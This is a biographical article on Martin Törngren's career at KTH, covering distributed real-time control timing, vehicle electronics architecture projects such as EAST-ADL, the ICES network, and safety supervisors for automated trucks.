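# Martin Törngren, professor of embedded control systems at KTH

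## Education, doctorate and first company, 1987–2001

Martin Törngren is a Swedish engineer who has been professor of embedded control systems at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm since 2002. He studies the computers inside machines, mostly vehicles, and particularly how to design them to act on time and fail without hurting anyone. According to his KTH page, he has more than 150 peer-reviewed publications.

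In 1989 Törngren wrote a report on anti-lock brakes. In these brakes, sensors measure how fast each wheel turns, and a small computer compares the readings. When a wheel is about to lock, the computer opens a valve that eases the pressure on that brake. This computer is an embedded control system, which is a computer inside a machine that reads sensors and controls the machine's motion or behaviour. Mechatronics is the joint design of such a machine's mechanics, electronics, control and software. The engineer has to choose them together because a slower valve, for example, needs a different control program.

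"Cyber-physical system" is a broader and newer term, in common use only since the mid-2000s, for a system in which networked computers and physical processes affect each other. In an automated car, for example, the braking computer exchanges data with the steering and engine computers, and each computer's effect on the car changes what the others measure next. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electronics and software working correctly or failing in a safe way. It covers a broken wheel sensor, because a false reading could lead the computer to release a brake the driver needs, but not a cracked brake disc. The usual remedy for a sensor fault is a program that detects it, switches off the anti-lock function and leaves the driver with ordinary brakes.

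### Training at KTH

Törngren took his M.Sc. in mechanical engineering at KTH in 1987, specialising in mechatronics. *Curriculum vitae for Martin Törngren* (2020) lists among his theses a report from the same year on a controller for a field bus, a shared cable that connects a machine's computers with its sensors and motors. After a year as assistant lecturer, he began doctoral studies in 1988. He earned the licentiate, a Swedish research degree about halfway to a doctorate, in 1992 with the thesis *Distributed Control of Mechanical Systems*, and the doctorate in 1995 with *Modelling and Design of Distributed Real-Time Control Applications*.

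Törngren was a research associate at KTH from 1996 to 2002. Until 2000 he was employed as *forskarassistent*, a fixed-term post for researchers with a recent doctorate. In 1999 KTH made him docent in machine design, a qualification for researchers who have shown independent research and teaching ability beyond the doctorate. It does not come with a post.

Törngren's doctoral thesis belongs to the Department of Machine Design, although the degree list in his CV gives the Department of Machine Elements for both research degrees. The CV's publication list puts the 1992 thesis under Machine Elements and the 1995 thesis under Machine Design, each with its own series code. A 1993 internal report also uses the name Machine Design. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints in Embedded Control Systems* (Sandström, 2002), a KTH thesis that Törngren co-supervised, places the Mechatronics Laboratory in the Department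 of Machine Design and has the same series code as his doctoral thesis. Most likely the department changed its name or merged around 1993, and Törngren kept the older name for the whole of his studies.

Much of Törngren's early work used the transputer, a microprocessor with built-in links for connecting it directly to other transputers, which made it well suited to control systems with several computers. The 1989 brake controller used transputers, and Törngren started the Swedish and Nordic user groups for the chip. At a workshop in Oulu in 1993, he, Bengt Garbergs and Hans Berggren presented a distributed test-bed for controlling machinery. In 1994 he and Richard Uusijärvi wrote about distributed control for mobile hydraulic machines. He also received the Saab-Scania award that year, according to his CV for "qualified contributions in distributed control systems".

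His most frequent co-author in these years was Jan Wikander, a mechatronics researcher at KTH. Their 1992 study of real-time control in physically distributed systems is the oldest article in KTH's *Publications by Martin Törngren*. In 1996 they published a methodology for decentralising control applications, which means deciding which control task runs on which computer. In a robot arm, the loop that steadies a joint can run on a small computer beside that joint's motor, while the calculation that coordinates the joints requires data from all of them, sent over the network. Each choice changes how much data is sent and how old it is when it arrives.

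### The timing problem

Törngren's doctoral thesis was about distributed real-time control, in which several networked computers must compute the right values and act at the right moments. According to the abstract on Avhandlingar.se, a catalogue of Swedish dissertations, the thesis aimed to provide a basis for modelling and designing such systems, then a recent field with large industrial potential. In a vehicle or a robot, placing computers close to the sensors and motors reduces wiring, and a manufacturer can replace one module without rebuilding a central controller.

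A digital controller repeatedly reads a sensor, calculates a command and sends it to a motor. Classical theory assumes that the readings come at perfectly regular instants (0, h, 2h, 3h, ...) and that each command takes effect a constant time τ after its reading. An engineer can use these assumptions to work out beforehand whether the machine will settle or oscillate. A processor that runs only a single loop comes close to meeting them, but they fail in networked computers that share processors and cables among many tasks, because readings come a little early or late and the delay varies from cycle to cycle.

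Törngren returned to this in "Fundamentals of Implementing Real-Time Control Applications in Distributed Computer Systems", a 1998 paper in the journal *Real-Time Systems*. He wrote it to address a gap he saw between computer science and control theory. Computer scientists had good methods for showing that a task finishes before its deadline, but meeting deadlines is not enough for a control loop, because a command that comes early also departs from the timing the engineer assumed.

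He therefore requires the computers to sample and act at precisely set instants, triggered by a clock and synchronized with each other, with a constant delay from sensor to actuator. Control applications are also often multirate, meaning their loops run at different speeds. A robot might correct motor current every millisecond and joint position every ten milliseconds, and the slow loop's command should then reach the fast loop at the same point in each cycle.

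The paper's timing model describes a control application by its behaviour in time. For a single loop, the description must include the period h, the instants of sampling and actuation, and the chain of activities between them. The total delay is τ = τ₁ + τ₂ + τ₃, where τ₁ is the delay from sensor to controller, τ₂ the calculation time and τ₃ the delay from controller to actuator.

Each term can vary even when the system is working correctly. A calculation on a shared processor waits while more urgent tasks run, and the time it takes may depend on the data. Messages on a shared network queue. In 1995 Törngren presented a conference paper on control over one such network, CAN (Controller Area Network, a data bus common in cars). When two CAN messages compete, the one with higher priority goes first, so how long a low-priority message waits depends on the other traffic on the network.

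Differences between clocks cause a subtler variation. Suppose a sensor computer and a control computer both run on 10 ms cycles, but their clocks differ by 100 parts per million. Their cycles shift relative to each other by one microsecond per cycle, so over 100 seconds the age of the newest reading varies across the full range from 0 to 10 ms. A ten-second test would miss most of that range.

In an example with invented numbers, a shaft turns at 100 rad/s and the delay from sensor to motor varies from 2 to 9 ms. By the time the motor acts, the shaft has turned a further 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 rad (about 11 degrees) at best and 100 × 0.009 = 0.9 rad (about 52 degrees) at worst. If the delay were always 5 ms, the controller could correct for it by adding 0.5 rad to every reading. With the varying delay, that correction is 0.3 rad too large when the delay is 2 ms and 0.4 rad too small when it is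 9 ms.

Old data can also make the loop unstable. If the same motor holds the shaft at a fixed angle, and the controller commands a speed proportional to the position error x, with gain K, then dx/dt = −K·x(t − τ). For a constant delay τ, the error dies away only if Kτ is below π/2, about 1.57. An engineer who measures a delay of 2 ms might choose K = 200 per second, which makes Kτ 0.4, and the shaft settles. With the same gain and a delay of 9 ms, Kτ is 1.8, and the corrections come so late that they push the shaft further past its target on each swing.

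Designing for the longest delay avoids this but slows the controller's response. The highest gain without any overshoot is about 0.37/τ, which is 184 per second at 2 ms but only 41 at 9 ms, so a controller designed for 9 ms reacts roughly four and a half times more slowly than one designed for 2 ms. If the delay can vary freely between zero and its maximum, the limit on Kτ also drops from 1.57 to 1.5, so a loop can be stable at every fixed delay in the range and still become unstable when the delay varies.

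One solution is to make the timing regular. The motor's computer could hold every command until exactly 9 ms after the reading, making the delay long but constant, so that the classical theory applies again. Törngren's requirements suggest this approach. The alternative, which he worked on with control theorists in Lund, is to let the delay vary and account for the variation in the control law.

### Lund, AIDA and Dicosmos

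Björn Wittenmark, co-author of a well-known textbook on computer-controlled systems, worked at the Department of Automatic Control in Lund. He and Törngren formulated the problem in a 1994 report, *Timing Problems in Real-Time Control Systems*. In 1995, Wittenmark, Johan Nilsson and Törngren presented a paper with the same title at the American Control Conference in Seattle. They analysed how random network delays affect a control loop and derived a controller by LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) design, which picks the commands that minimise the expected sum of squared errors and squared control effort when disturbances are random.

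Their optimal controller uses a timestamp on each measurement to work out how old it is. In the shaft example, if the whole delay lay between sensor and controller, it could add 0.2 rad to a reading 2 ms old and 0.9 rad to one 9 ms old. Usually part of the delay lies between controller and motor. That part has not yet happened when the controller does its calculation, so it can only rely on probabilities for it. Timestamps also help only if the computers' clocks agree, so the method needs the synchronisation that Törngren required in 1998.

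The collaboration produced a further report, *Timing problems in real-time control systems* (1998), by Wittenmark, Nilsson and colleagues. They included Martin Sanfridson, one of the doctoral students who continued the timing work under Törngren. Nilsson's research on random delays also provided much of the inspiration for Jitterbug, a MATLAB toolbox for calculating how delays and timing variation degrade a controller, as its developers acknowledge in *Jitterbug and TrueTime Analysis Tools for Real Time Control Systems*.

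At KTH, Törngren led two projects that turned the analysis into methods and software. AIDA ran from 1996 to 2002. The state agency Nutek and Volvo's research foundation funded it at first, and the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research funded its last two years. It produced a toolset that let engineers model a distributed control system and examine its timing before building it. *Towards a toolset for architectural design of distributed real-time control systems* (El-Khoury and Törngren, 2001), from the same line of work, describes a tool that simulates the control functions, the physical machine and the computer system together. An engineer can add traffic to the simulated network and see how it affects the machine's motion, which separate simulations of the controller and computers would not show.

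Redell (2003), another student in this line of research, pointed out in *Response time analysis for implementation of distributed control systems* that control engineers need to know the shortest possible response time as well as the longest. In the shaft example, a worst-case analysis alone would give 9 ms and leave out the 7 ms of variation.

Dicosmos ran from 1997 to 2001 as a cooperation between KTH, Lund and Chalmers, the technical university in Gothenburg. Volvo Technology joined in 1999. Törngren led the project and wrote its final report, *Integrated Real-time Computer and Control System Architectures*, with Wittenmark, Wikander and two others. His CV lists Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, as the funder, but Vinnova opened only in 2001, so the earlier money presumably came through a predecessor.

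From February to June 1998 he was a post-doctoral researcher in a unit for software technologies and automation at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy. A year later the Swedish Space Corporation brought him in as an outside expert to assess the distributed control system of its SMART satellite. With Peter Fredriksson he simulated the satellite's CAN network and redundancy logic, the rules for switching to backup equipment. Engineers outside the vehicle industry thus seem to have found a use for his speciality fairly early.

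### Fengco Real-time Control

By his own account, Törngren co-founded Fengco Real-time Control AB in 1996 to supply advanced tools for designing and verifying embedded control systems, along with consultancy. Its main supplier was dSPACE, a German maker of equipment for developing and testing control electronics. In 1997 Törngren, Henry Feng and Bengt Eriksson gave a conference paper on their experience with dSPACE's rapid-prototyping tools. Rapid prototyping means running a new control program on a powerful general-purpose computer connected to the real machine before building the final electronics.

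Fengco also sold the reverse arrangement, hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which the control unit is real and a computer simulates the machine around it. In the presentation *Real-Time Simulation for Control System Development*, Fengco application engineer Härberg (2017) showed such a rig, with real or simulated loads and a device for imitating electrical failures. He said it lets engineers cover more of the possible test cases. For instance, they can simulate a sensor wire breaking at motorway speed instead of testing it on a road. The simulator has to deliver every sensor signal at the right instant, so the company's products depended on the same kind of timing as Törngren's research.

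Fengco's founding date is uncertain. Törngren gives 1996, but his CV lists him as technical director from 1995 to 2000, and dSPACE's *Who we are* gives 1998. The 1995 date may include work done before the company formally started, and dSPACE may be counting from the year Fengco became its exclusive Swedish distributor. The 1997 paper shows that the people and the products were already linked before 1998, which supports Törngren's date but doesn't prove it.

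He was technical director while holding his research post at KTH, then sat on the board from 2000 to 2007, by which time he had been a professor for five years. Eriksson, whom dSPACE describes as one of the founders, stayed and ran the company. According to Automotive World's *dSPACE strengthens presence in Sweden* (2024), dSPACE set up its own Swedish sales company in January 2024, dSPACE Nordic AB, which took over Fengco's business, employees and offices with Eriksson still in charge. According to dSPACE, Petter Bellander, who had joined Fengco as an application engineer in 2009, became chief executive at the beginning of 2025. dSPACE Nordic has since taken on dSPACE's customers in the other Nordic countries.

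## Professorship, vehicle electronics projects and the ICES network, 2002–2014

In 2002 KTH appointed Törngren professor of embedded control systems, and he started a research group in its Mechatronics division. The group was first called Real-time Control, after the timing problem he had worked on since his doctorate, but that name soon became too narrow. Most of the projects he led over the next twelve years were about vehicles, whose makers needed computers that act on time and a way to plan and check the electronics of a whole car.

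The group also built small vehicles. It worked with Volvo Car to build FAR, a model car in which electrical signals replace mechanical linkages. Volvo Car later used FAR to evaluate electronic designs. Scania was the main sponsor of SAINT, a scale-model truck that final-year students developed between 2005 and 2007. Scania and Vinnova also funded CODEX, a research project that continued part of the AIDA work from 2001 to 2005.

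Three doctoral theses continued the timing research. Törngren co-supervised Kristian Sandström, who finished in 2002. Törngren's CV lists Jan Wikander as main supervisor, and the thesis lists a third supervisor, Christer Norström, who co-wrote all four of its papers. Törngren co-wrote none of them, so his part was probably small.

Sandström had worked on a scheduling tool for a vehicle manufacturer and found that it saved engineers less work than intended. The tool accepted only start times and deadlines, whereas control engineers think in terms of limits on variation, such as "read this sensor every 10 ms, give or take half a millisecond". Many pairs of start time and deadline satisfy such a limit. If each of 20 tasks has ten possible time windows, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and an engineer has to find one in which all the tasks fit on the processor. Sandström's methods derive the operating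 system's settings from the control engineer's limits.

Törngren was the main supervisor for the other two, Ola Redell (2003) and Martin Sanfridson (2004). Redell calculated shortest and longest response times, and Sanfridson studied scheduling that allows for some variation in a controller's timing.

### Many computers, many suppliers

In the early 2000s, a single function in a car could depend on several of its computers, called electronic control units. Different suppliers built these units, and the carmaker had to combine them into one working network. Software-driven devices already operated 80% of a car's functions, according to EUREKA News' *Towards common software standards in European cars* (2004).

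Each supplier could test its own unit, but faults also arise between units. For example, a new unit might send enough messages to delay those of the brakes. As a result, according to ITEA's *Paving the way towards revolutionary automotive software development*, a carmaker that added one component had to test it and then retest all the existing ones. A car with 50 control units has 1,225 pairs that could in principle disturb each other, and a fifty-first unit adds 50 more.

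From July 2001 to June 2004, ITEA, a European programme for industry-led software research, supported a project on this problem called EAST-EEA. ITEA's *Embedded Electronic Vehicle Architecture* lists Audi, BMW, DaimlerChrysler, Renault, PSA Peugeot Citroën, Volvo, Bosch and Siemens among the partners. Törngren led KTH's part from 2002, in cooperation with Volvo and with funding from Vinnova.

The project developed middleware, a layer of software between a program and the hardware, so that a carmaker could move a brake program from one supplier's unit to another's without rewriting it. It also produced the first version of what became EAST-ADL, an architecture description language. Engineers use such a language to describe a system's parts, connections and requirements in a fixed notation that software can analyse.

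EAST-EEA won the ITEA Achievement Award in 2004. Törngren lists the award in his CV, but it went to a consortium of 23 partners with a budget of €40 million. Carmakers and suppliers had formed AUTOSAR in 2003, a partnership that turned the project's middleware ideas into an industry standard. ITEA estimated in 2018 that 50 billion control units were based on EAST-EEA, assuming 100 units per car and 50 million cars a year for ten years. ITEA was making a rough estimate of its own programme's success, and it attributed everything AUTOSAR did afterwards to the project. KTH's share of that success cannot be worked out.

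### EAST-ADL and the brakes

While AUTOSAR dealt with the software itself, the description language developed separately, in a series of EU projects in which Törngren led KTH's work. The first, ATESST, began in 2006. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it aimed to revise the language completely, with better ways to describe a car's surroundings, its behaviour over time and the differences between model variants. The partners planned to try the result on functions such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead.

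Volvo Technology coordinated the follow-up project, ATESST2, from 2008 to 2010. It extended the language to safety functions that involve several vehicles or the road. The larger aim, according to CORDIS, was to move from documents to models. An engineer who changes a number in a written specification has to find every other document that depends on it, but software can find these dependencies if a model records them.

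EAST-ADL describes a vehicle at four levels of detail. For anti-lock brakes, the top level contains only the feature the buyer gets. The second breaks that feature into abstract functions, such as estimating the car's speed. The third shows the functions in more detail, along with the hardware that will run them, and the fourth contains the AUTOSAR software. Links between the levels let an engineer trace part of the design back to the requirement behind it.

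Volvo Technology proposed a brake-by-wire system as a test case for timing analysis in another European project. In this system, the pedal sends an electrical signal instead of pushing fluid through a pipe. In *Analysis Support for TADL2 Timing Constraints on EAST-ADL Models*, Goknil, Suryadevara and colleagues attached 31 timing limits to a model of the system. They did not belong to Törngren's group, but their example shows well what the language is for.

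The brakes must respond between 70 and 120 ms after the driver presses the pedal. At 90 km/h the car travels 3 metres in 120 ms. The system must read the wheel sensors every 10 ms, and all four brakes must act within 5 ms of each other, since a car that brakes first on one side pulls to that side. The central brake controller may use 40% of the total time, or 28 to 48 ms. The model stores this limit as a percentage, so the limit in milliseconds changes automatically if an engineer changes the total.

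Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that the pedal sensor takes up to 15 ms, the brake-force calculation 10, the central controller 48, the anti-lock function 15, the brake 15 and the network messages 22. The total is 125 ms, which is 5 ms too long, even though every supplier may have met its own specification. If the specifications exist only on paper, the carmaker might not discover this until the first prototype brakes late.

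The parts run at different rates and wait for each other, so checking the limits takes more than adding up worst cases. Goknil and colleagues therefore translated the limits into two other formal languages, one for simulating the system and one for model checking. A model checker is a program that explores every sequence of events a model allows and looks for one that breaks a rule. Tahir Naseer Qureshi, DeJiu Chen and Törngren published a model-checking method for EAST-ADL in 2012. It can only check the delays that engineers enter, so a wrong estimate for the network would still give a wrong answer.

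### Safety analysis in MAENAD

The third EU project, MAENAD, ran from September 2010 to August 2013 with a budget of around €4 million. It adapted the language to electric cars, which, according to KTH's *MAENAD*, depend more on software and have fewer mechanical backups. Volvo Technology coordinated again, and the other companies included Fiat's research centre, Continental and Delphi/Mecel. KTH worked mainly on comparing alternative designs, describing behaviour, and exchanging models with the simulation program Simulink and the safety analysis program HiP-HOPS.

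An engineer can use HiP-HOPS to trace how a false low reading from a wheel sensor might release a brake the driver needs. A fault tree starts from the brake's release and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

In a hypothetical example, the sensor gives a false low reading once in 100,000 hours, and a program that compares the four wheels misses one false reading in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the system would wrongly release the brake once in 100 million hours. If a voltage drop can disturb both the sensor and the program, wrong releases could be far more frequent, and the engineer will see this only if the model includes the power supply.

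*Analysis and Synthesis Concepts Supporting Engineering Scenarios* (Walker, Torchiaro and colleagues, including Chen and Qureshi, 2012) describes how EAST-ADL could support ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. The standard grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and lets engineers meet one D requirement with two independent components that each meet a B requirement. The requirements of a large system can be divided like this in very many ways, and the MAENAD partners worked on algorithms to find a good one.

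An association with members from Volvo, Hyundai, Bosch, KTH and other organisations took over maintaining EAST-ADL. ITEA calls the language established but gives production figures only for AUTOSAR, so it's hard to tell how many carmakers design with EAST-ADL. Volvo's involvement is the best documented. The company took part in all of these projects and, according to ITEA, was still using EAST-ADL models in simulation in 2018.

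Törngren was the main supervisor of the four students who worked most directly on architecture and models. Chen (2004) studied how to judge whether a control system divides well into modules, and later became an associate professor at KTH. Ola Larses (2005) wrote about the architecture of vehicle electronics, and Jad El-khoury (2006) built a platform for managing the models that different kinds of engineers make of the same product. Magnus Persson first worked in the EU project DySCAS on software that lets a car's computers reconfigure themselves, and then wrote a doctoral thesis (2013) on components that appear in several models.

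### iFEST and the tool problem

Models help only if engineers can move them between programs. A company may keep its requirements in one program, its control design in a second and its tests in a third, each from a different vendor. Linking every pair of eight programs directly takes 28 links, while connecting each program to a shared framework takes eight. With the framework, replacing a program means rewriting one connection.

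iFEST, which ran from April 2010 to March 2013, aimed to create such a framework. According to KTH's *iFEST*, the proposal came from ABB, KTH and the Swedish software company Enea, and ranked first in its round of applications to Artemis, the EU's funding partnership for embedded systems. ABB coordinated the project and Törngren was technical coordinator. His CV lists 21 partners, but KTH's and ARTEMIS-IA's *iFEST* pages both list 20, which is probably the official number. The total investment was €15.8 million, of which the EU paid €2.69 million.

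Industrial machines may stay in use for decades, much longer than the programs used to design them. A company that can't replace an old program without losing its models is locked in to the vendor. The partners wanted to make such replacements easy. ARTEMIS-IA also lists a target of showing a potential 20% saving in both development time and engineering costs over a product's life. The project received an Artemis recognition award in December 2013.

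Törngren was the main supervisor of two doctoral students who worked on tool chains. Matthias Biehl (2013) designed a language for describing tool chains and worked with El-khoury and Törngren on using such descriptions to generate the software that connects the tools. Biehl and Törngren won a best paper award for related work in 2012. Fredrik Asplund (2014) studied the safety risks of the tools themselves. For example, if a faulty link changes a 5 ms limit to 50 ms between the model and the test program, the brakes can pass a test they should fail.

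Thirteen of the doctoral students in Törngren's CV graduated between 2002 and 2014, and he was main supervisor for ten of them. Besides Sandström, he co-supervised Niklas Adamsson (2007) and Diana Malvius (2009). Margareta Norell was main supervisor for Adamsson and Malvius, who studied how companies organise the development of complex products.

### A year at Berkeley

Törngren spent 2011–2012 as a visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley. His host was Edward Lee, a computer scientist who has long argued that programmers need ways to specify when a program acts as well as what it calculates. Törngren's own work had started from a similar idea, and in September 2011 he gave a talk at Berkeley on timing in embedded control systems.

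The visit led to at least two joint papers. In 2012 he wrote with David Broman, Lee and Stavros Tripakis about the different viewpoints and languages that engineers use for cyber-physical systems. In 2013 he, Patricia Derler, Lee and Tripakis proposed design contracts between control engineers and software engineers. In such a contract, the software engineer might promise a delay of 4 to 6 ms, and the control engineer might promise that the machine will be stable as long as the delay stays in that range. Each can then change their own part without asking the other, which was hard when the control engineer assumed perfect timing.

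### ICES

Törngren's longest commitment outside his own research was ICES, the Innovative Centre for Embedded Systems, a network for sharing knowledge between KTH and industry. He and ten co-authors described its history in *Competence Networks in the Era of CPS*, a paper for a 2019 workshop in New York. By their account, KTH's work on embedded systems was split among separate groups in 2006. A seminar with industry followed in August 2007, and ICES opened on 3 September 2008 with six companies.

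Enea's *Nordic technology center to focus on system construction, architecture, and methodology* (2008) credits the idea for the center to Törngren, who became its director. It names five companies on the first board: ABB, Ericsson, Scania, Enea and the engineering consultancy ÅF, which supplied the chairman. Törngren said at the time that the biggest challenge was "bridging the gap between the business and university world".

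Part of the gap was that faculty hoped for research projects, while the companies asked for recruits and skills. Professors need grants and publications. For a company, a doctoral project takes years and may produce nothing it can sell, while a graduate who can already program a control unit is useful within months.

ICES helped KTH start a master's programme in embedded systems, which the companies had wanted. According to ICES's *Education*, the two-year programme covers hardware, software and how to integrate them. It had about 700 applicants in 2019. Applicants in Sweden can choose several programmes at once, so the number shows wide interest but is a poor guide to how many would have enrolled. Törngren also credits ICES contacts with starting the research project iFEST, and two of the three organisations behind that proposal were founding companies of the network.

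According to ICES, by 2019 it had 32 members and eight competence groups, in which people from different companies meet around a shared technical subject, and held more than 25 workshops and seminars a year. Its budget of about €200,000 a year could pay for organisers and meetings but hardly for research of its own; iFEST spent roughly 26 times as much annually. In 2008 the founders had expected ICES to become the world's leading centre for embedded systems technology within ten years, which was never realistic on such a budget.

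Törngren and his co-authors admit several difficulties. Academics have weak incentives to take part, because giving a seminar for engineers counts for little when universities hire. Members often lack time. The results are also hard to measure. If an engineer at Scania avoids a mistake after talking to someone from Ericsson, for example, nobody records it.

The people who ran the network wrote this assessment. Törngren was its director, and ICES lists four of his co-authors as board representatives. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problems, so these admissions are credible. Their evidence for the network's benefits is weaker, since growing membership shows that companies found ICES worth joining but not that it helped them build better systems.

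In autumn 2020 Törngren moved from director to scientific director of ICES. By then he was also running TECoSA, a research centre that had grown out of ICES contacts. ICES was still active in September 2026. Ericsson, Scania and ÅF (now AFRY), which were on its board in the first year, were still members, and Atlas Copco, Prevas, Saab and Stoneridge had joined. ABB and Enea had left the board.

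## Cyber-physical systems and automated driving, 2015–2019

The projects Törngren led in the 2000s were mostly about the computers inside a single car or truck. Anti-lock brakes rely on wheel speeds, which sensors measure directly. A self-driving vehicle also has to predict whether the cyclist ahead is about to turn, which no sensor measures. From about 2015, most of his work was on machines that make such predictions and sometimes have to coordinate them with other machines.

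Törngren had already worked on cooperation between vehicles. His CV lists a project with Scania on trucks driving in convoy, and in 2013 he published a reference architecture for cooperative driving with DeJiu Chen and his doctoral student Sagar Behere. If a truck gets a radio message when the truck in front brakes, it can respond before its own radar detects the change. It can therefore follow more closely, but its safety then depends partly on a computer in someone else's truck.

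Törngren also extended his work on cyber-physical systems to factories with "Current Status and Advancement of Cyber-Physical Systems in Manufacturing", a 2015 survey written with Lihui Wang and Mauro Onori for the *Journal of Manufacturing Systems*. In a robot cell, for instance, the robot, workpiece, network and scheduling software form one cyber-physical system, because a delay in any of them changes what the others should do next.

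Cyber-physical systems are hard to design because their parts affect each other in many ways. In *How to Deal with the Complexity of Future Cyber-Physical Systems?*, Törngren and Grogan (2018) argued that engineers lack adequate methods for dealing with this. They were particularly concerned with composability, the ability to combine components without harmful side effects. If a truck maker adds a camera, for example, its images may delay other messages on the network, its computer draws power and gives off heat, and each software update may change all of this. Engineers have a theory for each effect but no comprehensive theory for the combination, so they rely on rules of thumb.

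The other main gap, according to the abstract in Arizona State University's *Published in Designs*, is the lack of a systematic way to deal with complex, uncertain environments. Törngren and Grogan called for more research, more awareness of complexity and more collaboration between disciplines, but did not offer a tested method.

Törngren had raised a further difficulty a year earlier in *Complexity facets of CPS*, a post on his blog (martint, 2017). He wrote that designers can no longer foresee everything that might go wrong, so systems will increasingly have to manage risk while they run, but each added protection may make the system more complex. The same difficulty applies to his own best-developed proposal for automated driving, which adds a protective system to one that is already complicated.

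### Adding automation to an existing truck

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, known as its operational design domain. In 2016 Behere and Törngren published "A functional reference architecture for autonomous driving" in *Information and Software Technology*. A functional reference architecture is a template of the functions a vehicle needs and how they connect, without a choice of particular computers or sensors.

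In *Opportunities, risks and methodologies in a new era*, a talk to systems engineers in Washington, Törngren (2019) listed the basic functions of automated driving as observation, localization, object recognition, planning and control. The control function commands the steering, propulsion and brakes. If the planner receives only a list of objects and their positions, a manufacturer can replace the camera without rewriting the planner.

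ARCHER, a project that KTH and Scania ran from 2015 to 2018 with Vinnova funding, worked on fitting these functions into trucks that a manufacturer already builds. Its goal was an architecture for fully automated heavy vehicles with no operator, at a cost that would allow series production. Törngren led KTH's part and was main supervisor of Naveen Mohan, a doctoral student in the project.

*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (Mohan, 2018) describes a 2013 Scania truck with about 1,400 functional elements and 15,000 connections. Scania builds many variants from the same parts, so a change for one truck can affect others. Reusing these parts saves money, but engineers had designed them for trucks with drivers.

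ISO 26262 sets the strictness of a safety requirement partly by how easily someone can control the situation when a part fails. For the most severe faults in the most common situations, the grade is B if a driver can easily control the result and D if hardly anyone can. In a vehicle without a driver, a component built to grade B may therefore have to meet grade D.

Drivers also notice problems that software can miss. In one of Mohan's examples, software detects a short circuit in the entertainment system but can't detect the fire it has started without a sensor in the right place, while a driver would probably smell the smoke.

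Mohan used test results from Waymo, Google's self-driving spin-off, to show how much a backup driver matters. Waymo's cars averaged one disengagement, in which the automation fails or the test driver has to take over, about every 5,600 miles (0.178 per 1,000 miles). At that rate, the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2016 would have produced about 570 million disengagements. Most might have been harmless, but without a driver the system would have had to handle all of them.

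In two workshops, ARCHER's researchers and engineers compared five ways to add automation, from operating the existing truck mechanically to designing a new platform from scratch. They scored the options on criteria such as cost, reliability and ease of verification, and rated two as most feasible: connecting closely to the existing systems without changing them, and changing them where necessary. The scores were the opinions of a small group, but Mohan also had a technical reason to reject strict separation, since the automation's safety depends on the truck's own brakes and steering.

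Mohan, Törngren and Behere then studied Scania's electronic brakes. They went through more than 700 diagnostic monitors, programs that look for particular faults, and asked what would happen without a driver. The truck's existing backups could handle several of the failures, but the brake system could not handle about 40 of them by itself. For those, Scania would need either new components or extra functions in the driving system.

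Architects also have to decide before they know all the facts. Suppose the safety argument depends on a camera and a radar watching the same area, and the architects later learn from tests that road spray blinds the camera 40% of the time, leaving the radar without a backup. A wiper might help, but its power supply and control unit can also fail.

Mohan and his Scania colleagues developed ATRIUM, a process in which architects record each assumption and link it to the decisions that depend on it. When an assumption turns out to be wrong, the architects can find which decisions to reconsider. Reviewers preferred the results to those of a control group, and Scania began using a prototype tool. Mohan acknowledged a possible bias because most of the experts whose opinions shaped the work were from Scania.

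### The safety supervisor

The driving software is difficult to check even if the truck underneath it is well understood. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, proposed adding a simpler system that watches the main one and can take over from it. The design starts from what can go wrong. A hazardous event, in their sense, is a state of the vehicle and its surroundings that may lead to harm, and it can have four sources:

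- **Random hardware faults:** a chip or a sensor breaks.
- **Systematic faults:** a design or programming mistake is present in every copy of the system.
- **Performance limitations:** the system works as built but still misses something, such as a pedestrian in low sun.
- **Operational situations:** something outside the driving system creates the danger, such as another driver swerving into the lane.

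One remedy is to install two copies of the main system, so that one can continue if a chip breaks in the other. The manufacturer still has to show that the software is safe, and both copies may fail for the same reason. If they run the same neural network, they will probably overlook the same pedestrian. Two different designs are less likely to fail together, but if one detects a pedestrian and the other detects an empty road, the vehicle needs some way to decide which is right.

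Törngren and colleagues therefore made the two channels unequal. The main channel, which they call nominal, does the normal driving. It observes traffic, predicts what others will do, plans a path and follows it. The other channel, the safety supervisor, has a simpler model of the world and its own highly reliable sensors. It only has to drive for a short time, until the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, such as standing at the side of the road. Engineers can use more predictable algorithms for this limited task, which makes the supervisor easier to check.

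Stopping in a tunnel or in the fast lane of a motorway can be dangerous, so the supervisor must be able to do some limited driving as well as emergency braking, even though braking to a halt after every failure would be simpler still. A truck travelling at 90 km/h that loses its main channel 600 metres before the end of a tunnel needs another 24 seconds to get out. During that time the supervisor has to steer, keep its distance and find a place to stop.

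One part of the supervisor checks the main channel, while another continuously prepares a safe manoeuvre in case the supervisor takes over. The main channel supplies its diagnostic reports, detected objects and planned path. The supervisor applies two sets of rules to this information and to its own observations.

Internal safety constraints concern the health of the main channel and the vehicle. If the main channel reports a critical internal error, the supervisor takes over immediately. The supervisor also checks for errors that the main channel has missed, for instance by comparing the planned path with the vehicle's actual path.

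External safety constraints are about the traffic situation, which is acceptable as long as R̂ < R_max. R̂ is the estimated risk over the next Δt seconds, and R_max is the highest acceptable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and Δt has to leave enough time to react.

Suppose, to simplify, that R̂ is the probability of a crash and the limit is 1 in 10,000. A car cuts in front of the truck, and the estimate rises to 1 in 100. The main channel should then brake or steer away. The supervisor takes over only if the main channel does not respond or violates an internal constraint while responding. If the risk becomes unacceptable without an unusual event in the traffic, the supervisor treats this as a sign of an undetected error in the main channel and takes over.

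The supervisor can also fail, so in one version of the design it regularly signals to the main channel that it is working. If the signal stops, the main channel brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, because it no longer has a backup.

The idea has a precedent in the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, dependable controller takes over from a high-performance one. Simplex relies on engineers working out in advance the states from which the simple controller can recover. They can't list every situation that could arise on a public road, so Törngren and colleagues added the running estimate of risk.

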